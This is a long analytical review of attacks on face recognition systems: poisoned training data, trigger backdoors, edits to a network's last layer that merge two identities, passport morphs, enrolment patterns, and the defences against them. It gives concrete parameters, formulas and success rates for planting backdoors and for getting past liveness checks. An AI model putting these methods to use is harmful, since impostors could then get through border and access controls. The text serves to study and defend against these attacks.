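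Checking hashes loses a lot of data, though, because websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict downloader would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with a matching hash.

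A matching hash proves only that the picture is the one the curator hashed. If an attacker or someone on the curator's staff had planted that picture, the hash check will reject any corrected version of it.

### Labellers, insiders and ready-made networks

Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that the people who maintain, curate and download a collection are honest. A dishonest insider could do more than someone who buys a domain, because whoever edits the list of links can also change the labels.

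Hired labellers also have a lot of influence. Wang and colleagues employed 50 annotators for a month to clean two million pictures for a new collection. If they shared the work equally, each decided on about 40,000. A dishonest decision would look like an ordinary mistake. The fastest method, a yes-or-no question about each face, produced the most mistakes. In a trial with 30 celebrities, Wang and colleagues collected nine judgements per face and accepted an identity if four agreed. One corrupt labeller could do little under that rule, but collecting nine judgements for each of two million pictures would multiply the cost.

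Many operators never see any training data. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) explain in *FoggySight* that a face recognition company can download a public network that somebody else has trained. The company then depends on every choice that went into that network's data. A hash can show that the file is the one the publisher released, but not what the publisher trained it on.

US security agencies now treat flawed training data as a practical risk. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists expired domains and pictures gathered from the web among the dangers. According to CPO Magazine, the guidance advises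 buyers to take models only from suppliers that formally certify the integrity of their data. Buyers then have to trust the supplier, who may have relied on the same links and labellers.

### People who alter their own photographs

Some people in web collections want the model to make errors so that it won't recognise them. Fawkes, a free program released in July 2020, alters photographs before their owners post them. It had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. LowKey, a similar tool, followed in January 2021. Both make changes that people should hardly notice but that shift the embedding. A system that collects the pictures then connects the owner's name with features the owner's face doesn't have, so it should fail to name that person in an unaltered photograph.

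Taken literally, the training premise is false for any collection that includes such pictures. But they pose little threat to the passport gate, because the owners want the system to fail to recognize them and don't want to pass as somebody else.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested the tools on FaceScrub's 530 celebrities. In each trial, they altered all of one celebrity's posted pictures, then checked whether the system could name that person in unaltered ones. An ordinary network failed 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without protection. In this test, the network was already trained, so the altered pictures worked much like false faces at enrolment.

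Radiya-Dixit and colleagues still think that the tools are bound to fail, because once a company has copied a picture, its owner can no longer change that copy, while the company can later choose a training method adapted to the tools. The researchers ran the tools on pictures of half the celebrities and trained a network to give altered and unaltered pictures of the same person similar embeddings. The tools' users were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector caught 99.8% of altered pictures, with few false alarms.

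The company can also wait for a network that the altered pictures don't fool. An updated Fawkes fooled the network it targeted every time but failed against MagFace, a network that had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a network that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted from CLIP, a general image model. Switching tools doesn't help much, because a single unaltered picture online weakens the protection considerably. To counter unaltered pictures, Evtimov and colleagues had proposed that volunteers post decoy pictures whose embeddings lie close to those of the person they want to hide. The volunteers need two to four decoys for every unaltered picture if they know the network, and more if they don't.

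### The image filters of 2026

In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) addressed a different problem: few people keep using such tools, because the changes spoil their pictures. They trained 80 filters that imitate popular Instagram effects while also shifting the embedding. The table shows how often three open models still matched a picture with its altered version. "Moon" is a black-and-white effect. The table uses its stronger version, which they trained against the first two models but not against FaceNet.

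| Alteration | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86% | 99.7% | 52% |
| LowKey | 97% | 97% | 47% |
| "Moon" filter | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

In a survey, 630 people generally rated the filters as more acceptable than the older tools. But they saw the weaker versions, which work well only against ArcFace. The stronger ones sometimes distort noses or leave ghostly outlines. The protection also shrinks if both pictures carry the same filter, and the code is public, so a company could adapt to the filters. Lagogiannis and colleagues answer that people with little power can't expect guarantees, and that a filter is worthwhile if it gains time, gives cover or expresses protest. They tested only whether altered pictures could be matched and didn't train a recognition network on them, so the results don't show how the filters would affect training data.

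### An attacker who needs to succeed once

The argument about the order of moves is convincing for privacy tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game in rounds, with new pictures and a new model in each, and users of these tools must win every round for as long as their faces stay recognisable. The argument is much less reassuring about an attacker who wants to get through one gate while one particular model is running, because that attacker needs to win only once.

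Adapting is also harder for the trainer here. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a company can run them on thousands of pictures and learn what their changes look like, but it can't do this with an attacker's private method. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a tool with secret randomness for each user might defeat the adaptive defence, although nobody had built one. They also assume that the person in the picture can't influence the photograph the system later receives. An impostor at a gate can influence it by wearing the same pattern that the training pictures contained.

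The trainer keeps some advantages. An attacker who relies on faint pixel changes has to guess which network the trainer will use, and the first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the network it targeted. Wrong labels and swapped pictures don't depend on this guess. A trainer can also refuse all pictures newer than a certain date, which keeps out any attacker who started later. But waiting for a better model helps only with future visitors. If the trainer discovers the poisoning after a year and retrains, the impostor may already have passed through the gate many times.

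## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

An impostor who plants a pattern in the training pictures can use it to get past the face check for as long as the operator runs the resulting network. The attack requires the network to learn the pattern from a small share of the pictures and behave normally when the pattern is absent. Experiments since 2017 show that face recognition networks readily do both. The attack is much harder against a complete system with a real camera and a liveness check.

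### How a network learns a trigger

A typical attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a pair of glasses, a sticker or a faint pattern of stripes, and adds it to some of the training images.
2. The attacker gives all these images the name of one target identity, whoever they show. In a variant called a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images of the target and leaves the names correct.
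3. The developer trains the network as usual. The trigger is the only thing that the altered images share, so the network learns to respond strongly to it.
4. Once the system is in use, somebody wears the trigger in front of the camera. The network places the embedding in the region it has learned for the trigger, largely regardless of the face.

Normal testing misses the backdoor, as in the earlier example of the glasses. Le Roux and colleagues trained a ResNet50 network with and without poisoned images. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, the clean version wrongly rejected 5.8% of genuine pairs and the backdoored version 5.4%. For a smaller network, MobileFaceNet, the backdoored version did do worse at a stricter FMR of one in 10,000, with an error of 20.1% compared with 15.3% for the clean version. But a buyer who has only the corrupted version can't make this comparison, and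 would probably blame the errors on the training.

The clean-label variant is harder. If every altered image really shows the target, the network can recognise the target by the face, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. When Le Roux and colleagues put a small patch of random pixels on the images and changed the names, ResNet50 matched 100% of pairs of people wearing the patch on all seven test collections. When they left the names correct, it matched 0.1% to 2.5% of pairs.

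### Closed lists and open sets

The best-known early demonstration, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), used a pair of ordinary reading glasses as the trigger. It assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data, such as a corrupt member of a data collection team. Adding about 50 altered images to some 600,000 made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Different people could pass as the target by wearing the glasses, but a different pair had no effect. When the trigger was a single face picture instead of a pattern, five images were enough.

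Their networks recognised a closed list of people. Such a network has one output for each person, say an employee of a company, and the developer trains it on pictures of those employees. The attacker can therefore link the glasses directly to the chief executive's output. The developer has to retrain the network to add an employee.

Modern systems are open-set and have no outputs for the people in their training data. Suppose an attacker links the glasses to a film actor in that data. At a passport gate in another country, everyone who wears the glasses gets an embedding near the actor's, but the gate rejects them all because the actor has no template there. The earlier example, in which the glasses placed their wearer near Anna, works only if Anna's pictures are in the training data, which is plausible for a celebrity but unlikely for most passport holders.

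An attacker who wants to use the backdoor against people outside the collection has two other options. The attacker can make the trigger's region overlap with many people's templates, so that the wearer becomes a master face, or get a template into the trigger's region.

### An insider who enrols with the trigger

The second option needs an accomplice who is entitled to enrol. In the attack that Le Roux and colleagues studied most closely, an insider wears the trigger during enrolment, and the system stores a template that mostly reflects the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches that template. If the insider is an employee with access to a laboratory, any number of strangers can enter it under the employee's name. Earlier researchers had built such a backdoor into an open-set network only by changing the loss function as well as the data, but Le Roux and colleagues showed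 that altering images and names is enough.

This attack breaks two premises at once, because the enrolment is dishonest too. A clerk who makes everybody take off glasses, hats and stickers for the enrolment photograph would stop it, even if the network were corrupted. (Some patterns worn at enrolment also work against an uncorrupted network.)

Master-face backdoors would not need the insider, but they mostly failed. Le Roux and colleagues tried to make one person wearing the trigger match many people who had enrolled normally. The attack success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and the highest rates came from networks that had trained badly on ordinary faces. This fits the earlier argument that one face can't be close to many people whom training has pushed apart.

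### One corrupted model in a complete chain

Most research had tested each network on its own, although in a real system a trigger has to get through the detector, the alignment and the liveness check before it reaches the embedding network. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks into 20 complete systems and ran 15 attack scenarios, corrupting one model at a time. They used test images of 256 people. Half of the images showed live faces and half showed spoofs such as printed photographs, and each half gave about two million pairs of images of different people.

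They summarised each attack in a survival rate, the product of three shares: the trigger-bearing faces that the detector finds, the found faces that pass the liveness check, and the pairs of different people that then match. (For the detector, they used a standard score called average precision, which is close to a share.) For their best attack on the detector in one of the systems, this gives

0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 ≈ 0.934

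The next table gives the best result for each corrupted model in that system, which consisted of a MobileNetV1 detector, an AENet liveness check and the MobileFaceNet embedding network. The last column gives the best result in any of the 20 systems.

| Corrupted model | Test faces | Found | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate | Best of 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | live | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
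| Liveness check | spoofs | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 91.5% |
| Embedding network | live | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% |

The survival rates are not strictly comparable, because a corrupted liveness check has to let spoofs through, while the clean liveness check in the other two rows only has to accept live people who carry a strange pattern. The product also counts detection and liveness only once, although the insider has to pass both stages at enrolment too. It is therefore a stranger's chance of getting through after the insider has enrolled. An insider who fails to enrol can usually try again.

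Corrupting the detector works best, even though the detector only draws rectangles and marks the eyes, nose and mouth. In the attack in the table, Le Roux and colleagues trained it to mark these points rotated 30 degrees from their true positions whenever the trigger is present. The alignment step then turns an upright face into a tilted one. The later networks have never trained on tilted faces, and the embedding network gives nearly all of them similar embeddings.

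This attack depends heavily on the liveness check behind the detector. The second liveness check, MobileNetV2, accepted only about 2% of the tilted faces, and the survival rate fell from 93.4% to 0.9%. It stayed below 2% in all ten systems with that check. MobileNetV2 didn't stop every corrupted detector, though. Another attack trained the detector to report a face wherever a certain square pattern appears, and its best version survived in up to 84.1% of cases with the same liveness check. The insider enrols the pattern and the stranger shows the same one, so the system matches two copies of the pattern instead of comparing faces.

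### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

All three attacks in the table covered the whole face with a pattern of light and dark waves. Le Roux and colleagues added the pattern to the pictures digitally, and it would be hard to wear. It also hides much of what distinguishes one face from another, so even a clean network may confuse two people whose pictures both have it.

The tests with a corrupted liveness check allow a rough comparison, because the embedding network behind it was clean. The table shows how often two different people with the same trigger matched in systems that used the MobileNetV1 detector and the AENet liveness check.

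| Embedding network | Patch, clean network | Patch, backdoor | Waves, clean network | Waves, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 0.5% | 95.6% | 21.0% | 48.0% |
| ResNet50 | 1.3% | 97.2% | 64.7% | 95.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9% | 97.8% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.6% | 97.5% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| RobFaceNet | 11.5% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 95.7% |

The clean networks were tested on spoofs and the corrupted ones on live faces, and the patches differed slightly in size, so small differences in the results mean little. But the two triggers clearly differ. The patch works only because the network has learned it, while much of the waves' effect occurs without any backdoor. On RobFaceNet, the poisoning added almost nothing to that effect.

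A clean AENet liveness check rejected about four out of five live faces that carried the patch, presumably because an odd square on a face resembles the traces of a fake. The patch's survival rate was therefore only about 18% to 21% across the 20 systems, although nearly every face that reached the embedding network matched. A wearable mask pattern did little better, at up to 23.5%. The liveness check was the main obstacle for triggers that a person could wear, though it was not designed to detect backdoors.

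The thresholds in these tests were also loose. On the clean networks, which hadn't been trained on the patch, between 0.5% and 11.5% of pairs with the patch still matched. Border systems allow about one false match in a million comparisons. A stricter threshold would probably remove many of the matches caused by the waves. It might do less against a learned patch, because training has pulled faces with that patch closer together, but the study reports no test of this.

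### How many images the attacker needs

In the main experiments, 5% of the training images carried the trigger and a false name. In a collection of five million images, that would be 250,000 images under one name, which anyone who counted the images per name would notice. Le Roux and colleagues therefore reduced the share step by step for the patch on MobileFaceNet. The last column assumes a collection of five million images.

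| Share of images poisoned | Attack success rate | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 250,000 |
| 0.005 | 99.9% to 100% | 25,000 |
| 0.0005 | 99.5% to 100% | 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.4% to 4.2% | 500 |

The backdoor almost completely stops working somewhere between 2,500 and 500 poisoned images. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to how rarely poisoned images appear during training. The program adjusts the network after each batch of 1,024 images. When poisoned images make up a share of 0.0005 of the training data, every second batch contains one on average. At 0.0001, only one batch in ten does, and the network's response to the trigger seems to fade before the next poisoned image appears.

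If this explanation is right, the limit depends on the batch size and the rest of the training recipe, so it may differ for another developer's network. The 2017 attack with the glasses worked with about 8 poisoned images per 100,000, a smaller share than the one at which this attack failed, although it was tested on a closed list and with other networks. One poisoned image in 10,000 may therefore still be harmful.

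### A sticky note in front of a real camera

Le Roux and colleagues also used a trigger that anyone can buy, a beige sticky note held in front of the face. They photographed a note 20 times at different angles, used the pictures to poison the training images, and connected the resulting MobileFaceNet to a working system with a webcam. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the notes were added digitally. They then photographed ten people nine times over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of faces per day.

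The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures were taken on the same day, but only about 20% when they were taken on different days, apparently because the light and other conditions had changed. The 20% figure is more relevant, since an insider would normally enrol days or months before a stranger uses the template. That is still far too high for a door lock, especially one that allows several attempts. But the test involved only ten people, one camera and one detector.

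The trigger was also fragile. It failed when a hand covered two or more of the note's edges, someone drew a large circle on the note, or squeezing it made the light fall unevenly across its surface. The network had apparently learned to respond to clean edges around a large beige area.

Printed patterns aimed at the detector gave mixed results. The pattern that the detector reports as a face worked reliably on white paper, with a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the stranger used the same sheet. The pattern that misplaces the eyes and mouth made the detector switch back and forth between right and wrong positions, and Le Roux and colleagues did not calculate a survival rate for it. An unattended kiosk might accept a sheet of paper as a face, but a guard would notice somebody holding it up, both at enrolment and at the door.

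### Poisoned liveness checks

A corrupted liveness check is dangerous even without an insider. The attacker can show the camera a photograph of an enrolled person with the trigger added. The check accepts the photograph as a live face, and a clean embedding network then compares a real picture of the victim with the victim's template. The survival rate doesn't capture this attack because it counts only matches between different people.

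Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 10% of the liveness training images by adding a trigger to spoofs and labelling them as live. When tested alone, the poisoned liveness checks passed 99.9% to 100% of spoofs with the trigger. In the complete system described above, the result depended on the trigger pattern. Glasses got 86.6% of the detected spoofs past AENet, but a small patch got only 43.3% past it. A pattern computed specifically for this network got only 7% past it, probably because the alignment step damaged the pattern.

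A trainer who looks through the data might notice photographs of screens labelled as live people. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, designed an attack without wrong labels. Their trigger is a rapid variation in the blue part of a video, to which human eyes are less sensitive than to red or green. In frame j, they multiply the blue values by

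(1 − Δ) + Δ·cos(2π(j − 1)/T)

where Δ is the strength and T the number of frames in one cycle. At a strength of 0.07, which viewers can't see, the blue values vary between 86% and 100% of their original level.

Here too, the attack is difficult because a network can classify correctly labelled videos without using the trigger. An earlier attack of this kind had to alter more than half of the live videos. Guo and colleagues instead altered the live videos that are hardest for a network to classify, because the trigger is most useful there. In one version, they also weakened the features that the network uses to recognise a live face. At the camera, the attacker can use a stronger variation than in training, because nobody is inspecting the data by then.

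In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) used a neural network to blend the features of one chosen fake face image into still pictures of live people, with almost no visible change. A liveness check trained on the blended pictures, all correctly labelled as live, should then accept the chosen fake.

| Liveness check and test collection | Share of poisoned data | Error rate before and after | Attack success rate |
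|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 12.7% → 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 2.6% → 2.0% | 100% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 8.4% → 8.0% | 43% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues describe the attack as a realistic threat that hardly affects accuracy. In the first row, however, the error rate rose by half, which a tester might well notice. The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle, because someone who can replace half of a training collection is probably its supplier or an employee of the trainer, and has easier ways to corrupt the result. Hiding the poison from human inspectors seems to require much more poisoned data, since Le Roux and colleagues, who changed the labels, needed only 10%.

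### Defences for the trainer

The sharp drop in success below a share of 0.0005 suggests keeping the share of poisoned images under that level. Le Roux and colleagues recommend large collections with many identities and a limit on the number of images per identity. In a collection of five million images with a limit of 500 per identity, an attacker who puts all the poisoned images under one name can't exceed a share of 0.0001.

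Their second defence monitors training. A patch is easier to learn than a face, so a network trained from scratch learns a poisoned identity unusually fast. After every 500 batches, the program deletes the identity that the network currently recognises best, until it has removed ten. In tests with five networks, this removed the poisoned identity early, and the attack success rate fell to zero by about batch 3,000. The defence also deletes at least nine innocent identities out of thousands, with no visible effect on accuracy.

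Both defences assume that the attacker gives the altered images a single name. In one of their attempts to create master faces, Le Roux and colleagues instead put the trigger on random images and shuffled the names. People wearing the trigger didn't match people without it, but they matched each other in 95.5% to 100% of pairs when the embedding networks were tested alone. When the name bears no relation to the face, the best prediction is probably the same for every such image, so the network places them all in one spot. No single identity then has too many pictures or is learned unusually quickly. In complete systems, the patch version of this attack lost most of its effect, but the wave version still worked on most networks. An attacker might also choose a trigger that takes longer to learn.

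A trainer can also look for the triggers. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to check pictures for suspicious stickers, make-up, accessories or noise. They rejected a picture if at least three of the five models found something. On 200 pictures from two face collections, the vote caught all 27 poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 6 of the 173 clean ones. GPT-4.1 alone did better than the vote, making no mistakes on these pictures.

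A sample of 27 is too small to show that the method catches everything, because a method that misses one trigger in 20 would still catch all 27 about a quarter of the time. But the filter may not need to be perfect. If it found 90% of 2,500 poisoned images, the remaining 250 would be too few for the attack on MobileFaceNet to work. The false alarms and the number of queries are more serious problems. At the same error rate, a trainer with five million pictures would make 25 million queries and lose about 170,000 clean pictures, though newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. The question also lists the kinds of trigger that Wahida and colleagues had planted, and it refers to glasses that look digitally inserted, which real glasses on a real face would not.

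Wahida and colleagues also propose repairing rejected pictures by adding calculated noise until a classifier gives the correct name, and they report success in every case. This part is less convincing because the repair needs a classifier trained only on clean data, and a trainer who has one doesn't have the original problem. The repair also requires the correct name, which is what a system at a gate is supposed to determine.

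### Defences for the buyer

Many operators buy a finished network and can't inspect its training data. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a way to look for triggers using the network itself. For each person the network can recognize, the method calculates a small change to pictures of other people that makes the network identify them as that person. It then searches a catalogue of hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and false moustaches for the object that most resembles this change, and tests whether wearing it has the same effect.

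On 50 corrupted networks, the right kind and colour of object was among the first five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying everything. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, the figure was 20%. The method is much less useful for deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all. At a setting that caught 94% of the corrupted networks, it also flagged half of the clean ones, so a buyer who rejected every flagged network would reject half of the honest suppliers. Raj and colleagues suggest that these clean networks may have accidental backdoors, meaning that some hat or pair of glasses confuses them.

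The search also depends on a closed list of identities, because it checks the network's outputs one at a time. An open-set network has no output for each identity after training, and the buyer doesn't know which region of the embedding space to check instead.

Another approach, called model pairing, runs several networks side by side. Two networks from unrelated sources are unlikely to share a backdoor, so a face that one accepts and the other rejects is suspicious. Other researchers have shown that this works against backdoors that make one attacker match one victim, according to Le Roux and colleagues, who expect it to work against the insider attack too but didn't test it. At least one of the networks must be clean, and running several takes more computing power. Pairing would also do little against a pattern like the waves, which caused errors in most of the clean networks as well.

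### Backdoors without poisoned data

Clean training data doesn't rule out a backdoor, because someone can change the network after training. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes a way to make a network treat two chosen people as the same person by changing only the weights in its last layer. The method uses some photographs of the two people and needs no training or trigger.

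The geometry is simple enough to follow with the three-number embeddings used earlier. Anna's template is (2, 1, 2) and Berta's embedding is (2, −2, 1), with a similarity of 0.44. The difference between them is d = (0, 3, 1). The attacker changes the last layer so that it removes the part of every embedding v that lies along this difference:

v′ = v − [(v·d)/(d·d)] d

For Anna, v·d is 5 and d·d is 10, so the program subtracts half of d and gets (2, −0.5, 1.5). For Berta, v·d is −5, so it adds half of d and also gets (2, −0.5, 1.5). Their similarity is now 1.00, so Berta gets in. Anna's other photograph, (2, 2, 1), becomes (2, −0.1, 0.3) and scores 0.87 against the new template, compared with 0.89 before, so Anna still gets in.

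If embeddings had only three numbers, removing one direction would also distort the comparisons between many other people. With 512 numbers, an unrelated face loses on average only 1/512 of its squared length, and the angles between other people hardly change. The operation also shortens the embeddings of the two chosen people while leaving the variation between photographs as large as before, so some pairs of photographs end up too far apart to match. Zehavi and colleagues correct this by stretching the space a little in the direction that the two people now share.

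A similar change hides a person. If the attacker removes the direction in which all of Anna's embeddings point, only the random variation between her photographs remains. Her pictures then no longer match one another, so a camera network can't link her appearances on two streets.

Zehavi and colleagues tested both changes on FaceNet. Pictures of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, who look nothing alike, matched in 98.47% of comparisons. When they hid ten celebrities one at a time, the network failed to match two pictures of the hidden celebrity 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. Accuracy for everyone else fell by less than 0.05% in most cases. Several attackers could also make changes one after another without knowing about each other. Hiding all ten celebrities in one network lowered the success rate for each by at most 1.01%.

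For an impostor at a border, this attack is more practical than one that needs a trigger. Berta shows her bare face, so a guard can't stop her by telling her to take off her glasses. She should also pass the liveness check, because she is alive and carries no pattern. She doesn't need an insider, since Anna can enrol honestly, even after the attack. However, the attacker has to choose both people in advance, and someone has to persuade the operator to install the altered network.

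The attack leaves a mathematical trace, because removing a direction stops the last layer from producing embeddings in all 512 dimensions, and a standard calculation reveals the missing one. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this trace. Defences that look for triggers don't help, because the attack doesn't use one.

The training premise therefore requires that the network learned from clean data and that nobody has changed it since. Comparing the file's hash with one published by the original trainer would reveal any change. But developers often adapt a public network to a new task by retraining only its last layers, then publish the result. An attacker can pass off the altered network as such an adaptation, and the buyer would then expect the hash to differ.

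## Honest enrolment and template updating

Enrolment is honest if the image shows one person, the system stores it under that person's name, and nothing disguises the face. If enrolment is dishonest, the system can admit the wrong person even when the network is unaltered, its training data is clean, and the database is locked. Only the template from that enrolment is wrong. The network still computes correct embeddings and everyone else's template still works, so neither an accuracy test nor an inspection of the training data would reveal the problem.

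An applicant can break this premise with a blended photograph or a pattern worn on the face. If the system updates its templates automatically, a stranger can also break it months after an honest enrolment.

### One passport for two travellers

Many countries let people supply their own passport photograph. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduces the resulting problem with a story about a wanted man who can't fly on his own passport. A friend with no criminal record helps him by applying for a new passport with a morph, a picture blended from both their faces. The official sees a fair likeness of the applicant and issues a genuine document. An automated gate compares the traveller's face with the picture stored in the passport, so two people can share the document if the morph is similar enough to both (Ferrara and Franco, 2022).

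Making a morph takes little skill. NIST's guidance for passport and border agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), notes that phone apps and free desktop programs can do it. These programs may leave traces around the irises, nostrils and lips, but retouching the picture, or printing and scanning it, can remove them. Morphs work best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

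Criminals already sell morphing as a service. *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* (Busch, 2025) cites a Slovenian police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in the 12 months to September 2021. The customers were Albanian citizens who obtained Slovenian passports and travelled to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw. Nobody knows how common morphs are elsewhere. According to Ngan and Grother, the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

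### Why a blend matches both faces

Anna's template from the earlier examples is (2, 1, 2) and Berta's embedding is (2, −2, 1). Their similarity is 0.44, so Berta fails at a threshold of 0.60. The sum of the two lists is (4, −1, 3), whose length is √26, or about 5.10. Multiplying the sum by Anna's numbers entry by entry and adding the products gives 8 − 1 + 6 = 13, and doing the same with Berta's gives 8 + 2 + 3 = 13. Each woman's list has length 3, so both have a similarity of 13/(3 × 5.10), or 0.85, to the sum. If the sum were the template, both women would pass.

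In general, if two embeddings have a similarity of c, the direction halfway between them has a similarity to each of

√((1 + c)/2)

Two unrelated people's embeddings of 512 numbers have a similarity near 0, so an embedding midway between them has a similarity of about 0.71 to each. That is far above the threshold of 0.35 that Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) used for six open models in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*. A threshold of 0.35 accepts everything within about 70 degrees of a template, and unrelated people lie about 90 degrees apart, so their accepted regions overlap widely. The false match rate (FMR) stays low because training leaves empty space between people, and hardly any real face falls into the overlap.

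A passport holds a picture, and blending two pictures doesn't put the embedding exactly halfway between theirs, but it only has to land somewhere in the overlap. There is also room for normal variation between photographs. If new photographs of Anna usually score 0.70 against a clean template, they should score about 0.70 × 0.71, or 0.50, against the halfway direction.

The more people share a template, the less closely it matches each of them. With k unrelated people, the similarity to each is 1/√k, which falls below 0.35 at the ninth person even under ideal conditions. This fits a result that Chen and colleagues cite, in which an earlier method of enrolling one face for several attackers almost stopped working with ten attackers.

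To exclude every halfway blend of two unrelated people, an operator would need a threshold above 0.71, which would also reject many genuine travellers whose passport photographs are several years old. Better networks don't solve this. Busch describes a "morphing attack paradox" in which a more accurate system, at the same FMR, accepts more variation in a genuine face and therefore also accepts morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on a 2026 talk in which NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for five leading developers. Their algorithms reject far fewer genuine pairs than seven years ago, but are little if any less vulnerable to morphs. NIST hopes that the problem may disappear if developers learn to tell twins apart, which would require finer features than those a blend shares with both faces.

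### Detecting morphs

A single-image detector checks the submitted photograph alone for traces of blending. A differential detector compares it with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at the gate. The table shows how the two types have performed in NIST's tests. The 2020 figures come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), and the 2026 figure comes from Ngan's talk.

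| Detector | Genuine photographs flagged | Morphs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image, 2020, typical | 1% | more than 88% |
| Single-image, 2020, University of Bologna, on morphs made with the university's own methods | 1% | 5% |
| Differential, 2020, best | 10% | 16% or less |
| Differential, 2026, a leading algorithm | 1% | about 28% |

The Bologna result shows that a detector can learn the traces of one morphing program very well. Ngan and Grother found that single-image detectors still often fail on programs they haven't trained on. Differential detectors work better on new programs because they mainly compare identities. In 2020, most of the single-image detectors also flagged nearly every printed and scanned photograph, genuine or not.

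Even the 2026 detector would create a lot of work at a busy border. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 carries a morph. Among a million travellers, the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest people, so only one alarm in 140 would be real. Ngan suggests first running such detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

An airport that uses the alarms to stop people may want to offset the extra delays. Ngan and Grother mention that it could loosen the face recognition threshold, which admits more ordinary impostors. It could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. An officer who handles an alarm can look for a scar, a mole or an ear shape that appears in only one of the two pictures, although surgery or make-up may explain the difference.

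### A pattern worn at enrolment

A morph has to be made for particular people, but Chen and colleagues designed an attack that works for people the attacker has never seen. As in the insider attack described above, someone entitled to enrol, such as a student or an employee, does so wearing a pattern that strangers can later copy. Here the pattern is printed and covers the area around the eyes. The attack works on a clean model, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the training data.

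The attack exploits networks' heavy reliance on a small part of the face. When Chen and colleagues covered the eyes and nose in pictures of different people, the similarity scores rose considerably. Covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. They then computed patterns that cover the eyes and nose with new features, bringing the embeddings of different wearers close together.

Chen and colleagues designed one set of patterns on a single network and tried it on five others. Between 92% and almost 100% of the pairs matched, depending on the network and the picture collection. They also tested a conventional attack, in which the insider enrols with a bare face and only the strangers wear a computed pattern. Its success rate on the same five networks ranged from 0.2% to 85%, which suggests that making two disguised faces match is much easier than imitating a real one.

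For the physical tests, five volunteers enrolled with printed patterns and five others tried to pass as each of them, which gave 25 pairs. The access devices had liveness checks and allowed up to three attempts.

| System | Successful pairs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Huawei, online service | 2 |
| Tencent, online service | 8 |
| Alibaba, online service | 14 |
| ArcSoft, online service | 24 |
| Face++, online service | 24 |
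| MoreDian, access device | 5 |
| SenseTime, access device | 13 |
| Hikvision, access device | 25 |

All three devices accept people in medical face masks. When the strangers wore a mask as well as the pattern, all 25 pairs succeeded on every device, because the mask hid most of the rest of their own faces. Ten volunteers are too few for precise rates, but enough to show that some products on sale were highly vulnerable to this attack.

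Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt the attack in one of their complete systems, adding the pattern digitally. The detector found 97.6% of the faces, the liveness check passed 24.9% of those, and 97.1% of the remaining pairs matched, so the attack's overall survival rate was 23.6%. In the same system, a small patch planted through poisoned training data had a survival rate of 19.8%. An attacker who already has an insider therefore gains little by also poisoning the training data, except that the patch is smaller and less conspicuous.

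The 24.9% is hard to interpret, however, because Le Roux and colleagues also report that this liveness check rejected 96% of ordinary live faces. Either the check was practically unusable and the pattern passed more often than a bare face did, or the 96% is really an acceptance rate.

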